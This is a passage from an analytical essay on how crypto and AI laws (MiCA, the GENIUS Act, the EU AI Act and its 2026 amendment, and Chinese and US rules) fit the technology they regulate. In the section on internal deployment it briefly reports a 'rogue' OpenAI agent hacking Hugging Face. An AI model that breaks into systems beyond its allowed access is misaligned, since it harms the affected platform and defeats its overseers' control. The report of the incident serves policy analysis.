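The EU's Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive left out businesses that only swap one cryptocurrency for another. In July 2017 Binance opened an exchange of this kind, and within about six months it was the largest in the world by trading volume. In October 2018 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards on money laundering, listed five kinds of crypto business that governments should regulate, including crypto-to-crypto exchanges. It adopted detailed requirements for them in June 2019. The directive,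 which member states did not have to apply for another six months, covered only two of the five.

On the five-way test this is closest to answer (a), because the law left out the main new form of the business. The gap was narrower in practice, because an exchange that held its customers' coins arguably counted as a custodian wallet provider. Some countries also went further than the directive required. Britain, for example, included crypto-to-crypto exchanges. The EU closed the gap on 30 December 2024 by extending the duties to firms that need a licence under its main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). The answer at the five-year check in January 2025 is therefore (e), "it fitted".

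Years earlier, American officials had applied an older law that fit cryptocurrency exchanges better. In March 2013 the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit issued guidance that classified anyone in the business of exchanging virtual currency, for dollars or for another virtual currency, as a money transmitter. The existing rule covered people who moved money or a substitute for money on behalf of others, so officials did not need a new category for exchanges.

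### Writing MiCA while the market moved

MiCA took four years and three months from proposal to full application, and the market changed several times in that period.

| Date | Law | Market |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | | Facebook announces Libra |
| September 2020 | Commission proposes MiCA | DeFi programs hold about $10 billion |
| End of 2021 | | DeFi programs hold over $150 billion |
| January 2022 | | Libra's backers sell what is left of it |
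| May 2022 | | The stablecoin TerraUSD collapses |
| June 2022 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | |
| May 2023 | EU adopts MiCA | |
| June 2024 | Stablecoin rules apply | |
| December 2024 | Remaining rules apply | |
| July 2026 | Transition for existing firms ends | |

Libra, a stablecoin that Facebook planned with partners such as Visa and PayPal, prompted much of the law. Its value would have tracked a basket of currencies. Facebook had more than two billion users, and European finance ministers feared that if people moved their savings into Libra, central banks would lose some of their control over money. In December 2019 the ministers and the Commission declared that no such scheme should start in the EU until they had settled how to regulate it.

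The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), MiCA's formal name, sorts tokens into three types:

- e-money tokens, which track a single official currency, as dollar stablecoins do;
- asset-referenced tokens, which track anything else, such as several currencies or gold;
- all other crypto-assets, including bitcoin.

Only a bank or an electronic-money company may issue an e-money token, and it must buy tokens back at face value whenever a holder asks. An issuer of asset-referenced tokens needs authorisation unless it is a bank, and the European Central Bank can block an application it considers a threat to monetary policy. If people use such a token for more than a million payments and €200 million a day in one currency area, the issuer must stop creating more. The main duty for issuers of other tokens is to publish a "white paper" describing the project and its risks. Firms that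 run exchanges or hold customers' tokens need a licence.

The asset-referenced category suited Libra as Facebook first described it. But in April 2020, five months before the Commission published its proposal, Libra's backers decided to prioritize coins tracking single currencies, and that December they renamed the project Diem. American regulators would not approve it, and in January 2022 the backers sold its technology to Silvergate, a Californian bank. The asset-referenced rules began to apply nearly two and a half years later, in June 2024. *Fit for Purpose?* (Barling and Legler 2026), an analysis for the law firm Skadden, reports that nobody has yet licensed such a token in the EU, and that the Commission wants to know whether the cause is low demand or the burden of the rules. Tokens that track gold also belong in this category, but in 2024 they were a tiny part of the market. The category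 therefore gets answer (b), as open video systems did, because it targeted something that never spread.

TerraUSD, an "algorithmic" stablecoin with no dollars behind it, affected the law differently. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, which the system created on demand. In May 2022 holders rushed to swap, the system created vast amounts of new Luna, and Luna's price fell to almost nothing. The two tokens lost about $40 billion in value within days.

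The Commission's 2020 draft had suggested that some algorithmic coins would fall outside the stablecoin rules. The final text, which negotiators agreed the month after TerraUSD collapsed, applies those rules to any token that aims to hold a steady value against a currency or other assets, however it works. Holders of an e-money token must always be able to redeem it at face value, so nobody could legally offer a coin like TerraUSD to the public in the EU.

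### What MiCA leaves out

The European Union's legislators wanted MiCA to be "future-proof", so they defined crypto-assets "as widely as possible" and then listed exceptions. MiCA does not cover services that run "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", which excludes DeFi in its purest form. It also does not cover non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are one-off tokens that usually represent a digital picture or collectible.

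DeFi was small when the Commission wrote the proposal, and grew more than tenfold in the next 15 months. NFT sales rose from under $100 million in 2020 to about $25 billion in 2021, according to the data firm DappRadar. If MiCA had begun to apply at the end of 2021, it would have looked badly out of date. By December 2024, NFT trading had fallen far below its peak. A joint report by the EU's banking and securities regulators in January 2025 estimated that the money in DeFi equaled only 4% of the value of all crypto-assets. Most people traded through companies such as Coinbase and Binance, which MiCA covers.

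The limits of both exceptions are unclear. A picture with its own serial number does not automatically count as unique, and legislators wrote that issuing NFTs in a large series suggests they are interchangeable and so within the law. The best-known collections typically had 10,000 similar pictures, so they may not be exempt. DeFi services often have a company that runs the website or a small group that can change the program, and legislators did not say how much of this a service can have and still be "fully" decentralised. These cases get answer (d), since only a regulator or a court can settle them.

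Freshfields, a law firm, attributes other gaps to things that legislators deliberately left out or that developed later. Prediction markets are an example. On one of them, Polymarket, people bet more than $3 billion in stablecoins on the 2024 American presidential election. Barling and Legler note that such bets could count either as crypto services under MiCA or as financial contracts under the EU's older investment law. The same is true of perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on a token's price with no expiry date. Waismann's point about things that nobody had conceived of applies only partly here, because perpetual futures were already common in 2020. They are hard to classify because they resemble products in two existing legal categories.

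### After MiCA began to apply

The stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024, according to *Article 149 Entry into force and application*, a page from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The American company Circle got a licence for its dollar coin, USDC, when the stablecoin rules began to apply. Tether, whose coin made up about two-thirds of all stablecoins by value, did not seek one. It objected most to a rule that issuers must keep at least 30% of their reserves in banks, arguing that a failing bank could take a stablecoin down with it. This nearly happened to Circle in March 2023, when $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck for a weekend in the collapsing Silicon Valley Bank and USDC fell below 90 cents.

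Coinbase stopped offering Tether's stablecoin to European customers in December 2024. ESMA then told all platforms to end trading in unlicensed stablecoins by the end of March 2025, and Binance stopped offering spot trading in them that month. Europeans could still hold Tether in their own wallets and trade it through DeFi, where MiCA gives them no protection.

The e-money rules describe Tether's coin accurately, and its issuer refused the terms, so this should not count as obsolescence. Nearly all stablecoins in use in 2024 tracked a single currency, so this part of MiCA gets answer (e), as do the rules for exchanges. The Commission seems to be reconsidering whether it is wise to shut the most popular stablecoin out of regulated platforms, but that is a separate question from whether the rules were obsolete.

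MiCA also let member states keep existing firms under national rules until 1 July 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the data firm Kaiko found that about 210 of more than 1,200 registered firms had obtained a licence (Lambert, 2026, *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers*). Barling and Legler give 227 licensed firms in 25 countries of the European Economic Area, while the law firm William Fry's *European Commission launches MiCAR review* gives about 170 in 18 member states. By all three counts, most of the old firms had no licence. On 23 June ESMA (2026) warned that "significant providers" might be among the unlicensed firms, and told those firms to immediately stop taking on EU customers.

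A low number of licences is weak evidence that the law is a bad fit. The 2018 directive required little more than registration and identity checks, so some of the 1,200 firms were probably never serious businesses. Legislators also meant the licence to be harder to get.

### The Commission's reviews

Unlike the American email law, MiCA set deadlines for reviewing whether it was still suitable. According to the European Parliament's *Digital finance*, a summary of the law, the Commission had to report on new developments, including NFTs, before 30 December 2024. A full report on how MiCA works is due by 30 June 2027. The Commission opened a consultation in May 2026, more than a year after the first deadline. According to Cahill, another law firm, the consultation serves both reports. Its 86 questions cover almost the whole law.

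In the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on the functioning of EU crypto-assets rules* (2026), officials explain that both crypto markets and foreign regulation have changed since they developed MiCA. Barling and Legler's account suggests that foreign regulation is the greater worry:

- MiCA has no way to recognise another country's stablecoin rules, so a foreign issuer must set up in the EU and comply in full, even if its home regulator is just as strict.
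- Some issuers sell the same coin from both an EU and a foreign company. In a panic, holders of the foreign tokens might redeem them in the EU and drain the reserves there. The Commission now accepts that MiCA does not ban this for all stablecoins, and asks whether it needs safeguards.
- Strict rules for euro stablecoins apply wherever the issuer is based. They may have discouraged companies from creating any, and euro coins are still a small fraction of the market.
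- Neither issuers nor exchanges may pay interest on stablecoins, and the Commission asks whether to relax this.

The European Commission asks how to measure decentralisation, and whether licensed firms that connect customers to decentralised finance (DeFi) programs should check the programs first or be liable when they fail. It does not propose to drop the DeFi exception. According to Euronews' *Exklusiv* (2026), the EU plans to reform the rules in 2027, under pressure from the Trump administration.

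### The GENIUS Act

Senators introduced the first version of the GENIUS Act in February 2025, more than ten years after Tether launched, and President Trump signed the Act on 18 July 2025. It covers "payment stablecoins", which the law firm Dechert describes in *GENIUS Act* as coins for payment or settlement rather than investment. The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reports that issuers must back their coins fully with dollars or similarly liquid assets, and that those with more than $50 billion of coins must have yearly audits. Only Tether and Circle exceeded that amount when Trump signed the Act.

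The GENIUS Act takes effect 18 months after Trump signed it, or 120 days after the main regulators finish their rules if that is sooner, according to *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators missed their deadline of 18 July 2026 (The Block, *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules*, 2026). The OCC issued its main rule on 21 October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). Because the main rule came less than 120 days before the 18-month date, the Act takes effect on that date, 18 January 2027. From then, only licensed issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, although exchanges may keep selling some unlicensed ones until July 2028.

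The GENIUS Act will take effect just under two years after it was proposed, less than half the time MiCA took. Unlike MiCA, it also lets foreign issuers in if the Treasury judges their home rules comparable. No one can judge whether the Act is obsolete before it takes effect in January 2027, but the signs are good because the stablecoins Congress described are the ones people use.

The US GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest on stablecoins because banks feared losing deposits to them. The Act already has a gap, because it does not clearly stop exchanges from paying customers "rewards" for holding stablecoins, as Coinbase does with USDC. The EU's MiCA regulation applies its ban to exchanges as well. Congress also left algorithmic coins like TerraUSD to a Treasury study.

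### The missing American market law

The United States has no equivalent of MiCA's rules for exchanges and other tokens. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Clarity Act (*Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, 2025), which would divide oversight between the securities and commodities regulators. A token could move from one regulator to the other once its blockchain counted as "mature". The bill would also exempt some DeFi and order a study of NFTs.

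Disputes over DeFi, ethics rules and stablecoin rewards kept the CLARITY Act's supporters in the Senate short of the 60 votes they needed (Mathew, *CLARITY Act Stalls*, 2026). A procedural vote failed on 15 September 2026 (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026), and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime*, 2026).

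Courts have had to apply securities law instead. A 1946 Supreme Court case about shares in orange groves defined an investment contract as money put into a common venture in the hope of profit from other people's work. In 2023 a federal judge applied that definition to the token XRP and held that its maker, Ripple, had sold securities when it sold XRP directly to institutions but not when it sold XRP to the public on exchanges. In Favaretto Salvador's terms, American crypto exchanges face a legal gap and an uncertain old rule, and there is no new law that could be obsolete.

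### Did the longer wait help?

MiCA's stablecoin rules took effect nearly ten years after Tether launched, and its rules for exchanges almost 16 years after bitcoin did. The GENIUS Act will take effect more than 12 years after Tether's launch. These laws generally fit the technology better than the law on digital tape did, but the response lag does not explain which parts fit. MiCA's rules for exchanges and dollar stablecoins fit because drafters could watch people use both. Its rules for asset-referenced tokens did not, because drafters wrote them in response to a plan that Facebook had announced only 15 months before the proposal. The deadline for the 2018 directive came eleven years after bitcoin's launch, but the directive still fit poorly because trading had changed since the draft.

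Waiting to legislate may also have worked better for crypto than it would for a technology that keeps growing, because much of what legislators failed to cover, such as NFTs, shrank on its own. The delay still hurt customers. When the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. MiCA's requirement that exchanges keep customers' money separate from their own began to apply two years later, and Congress has still not passed such a requirement.

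## The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven months after it proposed MiCA, and both markets changed while legislators were negotiating. A stablecoin collapsed during the MiCA talks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during the AI Act talks. The Commission's draft of the AI Act did not mention the class of AI to which ChatGPT belonged. Negotiators had few laws to copy because regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

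### A draft that sorted AI by purpose

The Commission's draft classified AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Chatbots and deepfakes had to be labelled. Nearly all other systems faced no new duties. The approach came from EU product-safety law, under which a machine must be safe for its intended purpose.

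Unlike a program that sorts CVs, a large language model has no obvious purpose, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The drafters could have known about this problem, since OpenAI began giving selected companies access to such a model, GPT-3, in June 2020. But few people had used one when they wrote the draft. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, on 30 November 2022.

If legislators had passed the draft unchanged, OpenAI would have had to tell ChatGPT's users that they were talking to a machine and do little else. The draft listed ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT for that purpose. A firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements itself, including documenting training data it had never seen. This outcome is answer (a) on the five-way test because the law would have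 left out the main new form of the technology.

### How general-purpose models got into the text

The Council and the Parliament added the rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. They did so in stages, on dates that European Sources Online gives for all but the first:

- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's meetings, drafted a clause under which selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act.
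- On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted nearly the opposite position. Makers of general-purpose systems that customers could put to high-risk uses would have to meet high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how, unless they excluded all such uses in their instructions.
- On 14 June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", such as reducing foreseeable risks and, for generative ones, summarising the copyrighted material in their training data.
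- On 9 December 2023 the two institutions agreed on a chapter about general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had argued the month before for codes of conduct instead.

The Council voted six days after ChatGPT's release, so its members had written their clause on general-purpose AI before anyone could react to the chatbot. The Parliament's text came after the release. The final Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

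Legislators signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. They had fixed the draft's largest mismatch with current technology before anyone had to comply. Slow negotiations gave them time to do this, which complicates the usual complaint about slow lawmaking.

### The four main parts and their dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's formal name, combines four sets of rules.

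Article 5 bans certain practices outright. According to *AI Act*, an outline on the European Commission's website, these include manipulating people harmfully, recognising emotions at work or school, and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases.

Under Article 6, AI systems are high-risk if they are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or if they are used in areas that Annex III lists, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Their makers ("providers") must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems ("deployers") have lighter duties.

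Article 50's transparency rules require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. The fourth set of rules is the chapter on general-purpose models.

The Act's application dates differ by part. The 2024 column in the table follows Article 113 as legislators first adopted it, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions* reproduces. The last column measures time from the April 2021 proposal, except for the new bans.

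| Part | Date set in 2024 | Date now | Proposal-to-application time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| Bans added in 2026 | | 2 December 2026 | about 1 year |
| High-risk, listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
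| High-risk, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The figure for general-purpose models is too long in one sense, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. It is about two years and eight months if counted from the Council's December 2022 text. The response lag is the same length if counted from ChatGPT's release, and about five years if counted from when companies first used GPT-3. The high-risk rules will have taken longer to go from proposal to application than any other law described so far.

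### How the parts already in force fit

The original bans get answer (e), "it fitted", for February 2025. Some of them targeted practices that were rare in Europe, which would normally suggest (b), but a ban may work by keeping a practice rare. They did miss one harmful product, apps that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. DeepNude had already appeared in 2019, and dozens of imitators followed.

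The chapter on general-purpose models, apart from its compute threshold, also fitted the technology when it took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes two passages from the preamble. One gives large generative models as a typical example, and those were the models people were using. The other treats a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. GPT-2 had more than that in 2019, so the figure excludes very little, but it does no harm because it is only an indication.

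The transparency rules fit chatbots and image generators, so they get (e) for August 2026. Companies had little time to study the Commission's interpretation of the rules. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duties applied.

### The missing standards

The Act's articles on high-risk AI systems are deliberately general. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without setting a figure, because the right figure for a tumour detector would not suit software that marks exams. The EU leaves these details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A firm does not have to follow them, but if it does, authorities presume that it complies with the matching articles.

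According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and in June the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

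The general-purpose chapter began to apply on time, though it has no harmonised standards either, and the Commission had not asked for any by October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025, nine months before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them. The result was *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, though the Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have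 begun to apply.

The regulation is best known for the postponement, but it also changed the rules. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so software meant only for convenience or efficiency is no longer high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. It mostly moved AI in machinery out of the Act and into machinery law. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, and only have to take measures to support this.

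It also added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The Commission's outline counts the two as a single ninth banned practice. The preamble attributes the change to "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of such tools.

Under these bans, a company breaks the law if it sells a system for making this material. It also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The second condition covers a general image generator even if its provider never intended it for this purpose. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, and they fit the tools in use.

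### Agents that act through their users' accounts

By late 2026, companies were selling agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A user can connect one to an email account, a calendar and a payment card, and it will answer messages, book travel and buy things.

The Act has no separate term for agents, as Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* points out, but its definitions include them. Article 3(1) covers systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Legislators dropped the 2021 draft's reference to "human-defined objectives", which would have invited arguments about agents that set their own intermediate goals. The Commission agrees that agents are covered, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes its answer that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model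 and will usually count as an AI system.

The AI Act's bans apply to agents, its chapter on general-purpose models applies to the models inside them, and Article 50 applies when they talk to people. Digitalisierung & Recht gives the example of xAI's Grok Bot, which has been able to make telephone calls for American users since 4 November. xAI's terms make the user solely responsible for the call. In the EU, Article 50(1) would require the provider to build the agent so that the person who answers knows it is a machine, and the provider could not shift that duty to the user by contract.

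The rules that matter most for an AI agent with access to someone's bank card are those on logs (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14), but they apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not include shopping or email. If an agent deletes a year of messages or buys the wrong flights, its provider has broken neither article. Data protection and consumer law may still help the user.

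Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. This closely resembles the Council's proposal of December 2022, which legislators left out of the final Act. The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in May.

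Suppose that a small firm uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. Somebody must then carry the duties of a high-risk provider, and scholars disagree about who:

- *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that tests how agents behave over long exchanges, concludes that the duties in Articles 9 to 17 fall on the company that provides the agent.
- *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses Article 25, under which anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The agent's maker still has to ask which uses are reasonably foreseeable.

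If the maker has excluded hiring everywhere it should, Article 25 puts the provider's duties on the small firm, which would then have to manage the risks of a system it cannot inspect and document how it works. Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to help, unless it has specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The same sentence in the terms of service could therefore free the maker from the high-risk duties and from helping the customer who takes them on.

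The reading in *Boiling the Frog* gives a more sensible result, since the maker is the one who can test the agent, but the Article 25 reading follows the text more closely. If the high-risk rules had begun to apply in August 2026 as planned, the answer would have been (d) for general-purpose agents, because only a regulator or a court could have said who was responsible, and (e) for ordinary CV-sorting software.

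### Teams of agents

Companies also run teams of agents that divide up a job. *Boiling the Frog* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, when linked actions connect several AI systems in one use, the whole arrangement is high-risk. If one agent collects applications, another scores them and a third writes the rejection letters, the provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that only the second makes decisions about people. The paper interprets this to mean that the rules could reach all general-purpose models. That seems too broad, because most teams do nothing listed in Annex III and providers can exclude the listed uses.

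The guidance assumes that somebody designed the team for a purpose. But agents could also start working together without anyone planning it, and such a team would have no intended purpose to classify under Article 6.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models can deal better with teams of AI agents. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development and use, whatever the purpose. The article does not mention teams, so the companies and the Commission would have to decide that testing one agent at a time is not enough.

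The 2026 amendment mentions agents once, in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI a testing body is competent to check. The annex places "agentic AI" under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". But another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include nearly every agent on sale, so it is unclear which code a testing body should use for them. The Commission has delegated power to correct the list.

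The amendment helps more with supervision. Under the signed text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone will generally supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One regulator can then examine both an agent and its underlying model, whereas up to 27 national authorities might otherwise have examined the agent.

### Models used inside the companies that build them

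AI companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and may never sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The most worrying internal use is designing and training the next models, because a mistake could carry over into them. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The Act does not name internal use, unlike SB 53, a Californian law.

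The first argument for coverage is that the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service (Article 2(1)(a)), which includes supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (Article 3(11)). A company that builds a system and gives it to its own staff in Paris seems to fit this definition. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the Union (Article 2(1)(c)).

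The arguments against covering internal use rest on two exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo thinks the provisions are compatible. In his view, the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally, unless the company made it only for scientific research, and does not apply to the research, testing and development that come before.

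His reading is persuasive for a model that helps the legal department. It is weaker for a model that designs new models, since a company could call that scientific research, though critics could answer that the purpose is to make a product. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, which weakens his reading further, because a model that staff use only in San Francisco is not for "own use in the Union". Europeans may later use a successor that the model helped to train, but calling the successor the model's "output" stretches the meaning of that word.

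The duties on models, as opposed to systems, may also not cover a model that a company uses without placing it on the market. Article 2(1)(a) applies them to companies "placing on the market" a general-purpose model and does not mention putting one into service. Recital 97, in the preamble, offers support to both sides. It excludes models that a company uses before placing them on the market "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", but the preceding sentence applies the Act's duties to models with systemic risk in every case.

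The Act applies more easily to a model that a company eventually sells. Pistillo notes that the duty to reduce systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including development, and that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A model that a company never sells could fall outside all of these rules. Internal use gets answer (d) on the five-way test.

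The Commission has started to investigate what happens inside AI companies. On 2 August 2026, days after a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the consequences of incidents at AI companies. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At a meeting that month, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments that included the automation of AI research. If the Commission demands answers about models that were never on sale, a company may go to court,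 and judges would have to decide whether the Commission has that power.

### For and against the delay

The official reason for postponing the high-risk duties, given in the amendment's preamble, is that the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the rules. Firms would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, pay for compliance on that basis, and perhaps pay again when the standards arrived. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to its press release, *AI Act* (2026), the delay is meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

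This is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show that compliance was impossible. Standards are voluntary, and a firm may prove that it meets an article in other ways. The general-purpose chapter began to apply without any standards. The comparison is imperfect because that chapter mainly concerns a few large developers, while the high-risk rules also cover small firms that cannot afford to interpret a vague article themselves.

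In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a law professor, says she thinks the EU used the time badly. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU only gained more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later date doesn't reduce those demands. By contrast, civil society groups have pressed EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

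The delay also allows more systems to qualify for a permanent exemption. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on sale when the duties start must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling a single unit in time exempts every identical one. Developers of software for sorting job applicants now have 16 more months to release products that may never have to meet the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

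The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators made those two dates fixed. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another delay.

The Commission can update some of the Act in the meantime. Article 7 gives it delegated power to add uses to Annex III, so it could add agents that spend their users' money. But only the Parliament and the Council can change the definition of high-risk, which depends on what the provider intended and is the part of the Act that fits agents worst. In the 2026 amendment, they made providers responsible for fake nudes they should have foreseen, but they kept the intent-based test for high-risk systems.

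## AI rules in the United States, China and South Korea

The EU drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT existed and spent more than three years amending it. China, South Korea and several American authorities mostly started later and finished sooner, so technology had less time to change after they wrote their drafts. The table lists the main rules, including some that politicians withdrew before anyone had to comply.

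| Rule | Proposed | Passed or issued | Application date | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | In force |
| US executive order on AI | No public draft | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 (reporting duties) | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US rule on worldwide chip exports | No public draft | January 2025 | 15 May 2025 (planned) | Officials dropped it on 13 May 2025 |
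| Colorado, SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | Legislators replaced it before it applied |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Spring 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | In force, without fines for at least a year |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
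| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet applicable |

### China's four-month rule

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build rivals, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services. The final measures took effect on 15 August. The regulator could move much faster than the EU because it was writing rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, so the legislature did not have to pass a new one.

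The draft demanded things that no company could deliver. Whatever a service generated had to be true and accurate, although language models regularly produce plausible falsehoods. The regulator and six other agencies softened the text before issuing it:

- Companies now had to take effective steps to make output more accurate, instead of guaranteeing accuracy.
- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version still told them to fix the model but set no deadline.
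- Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public fell outside the measures. The draft had covered research and development.
- Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people needed a security assessment, not every service.

Companies still had to keep their output in line with "core socialist values".

Officials probably made these changes mainly for economic reasons, since they did not want Chinese companies to fall behind American ones. But the changes also corrected a technical mistake in the draft, which treated a language model like a database whose owner can check every entry. On the five-way test, the final measures are classed as (e), "it fitted", for August 2023, because they covered the chatbots and image generators that people were using.

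China has also regulated one kind of product at a time. A rule on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and similar media, took ten months to write. Officials published the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023. Its definition included software that generates text, so it formally covered chatbots. But it contained little about training data, and three months after it took effect the regulator published a draft on generative AI. Draft rules on labelling came out in September 2024. Since September 2025, the rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities, which would require companies to watch for users who become emotionally dependent.

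This approach ties each rule to a product that officials have already seen, but it works only if officials keep writing new rules. The 2023 measures regulate what a service generates, so they do little for a user whose AI agent buys the wrong flights.

### Two American rules that ended with a change of president

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it required federal agencies to write guidance or reports. Its requirements for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of the most powerful models, which the order defined by training compute, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests. The department had 90 days to start collecting this information, so the duty began in January 2024.

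Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as his party's election platform had promised. The reporting duty had lasted about a year. The duty gets (e) for January 2024 because it described the kind of models that the leading companies were building then and were still building when Trump revoked the order.

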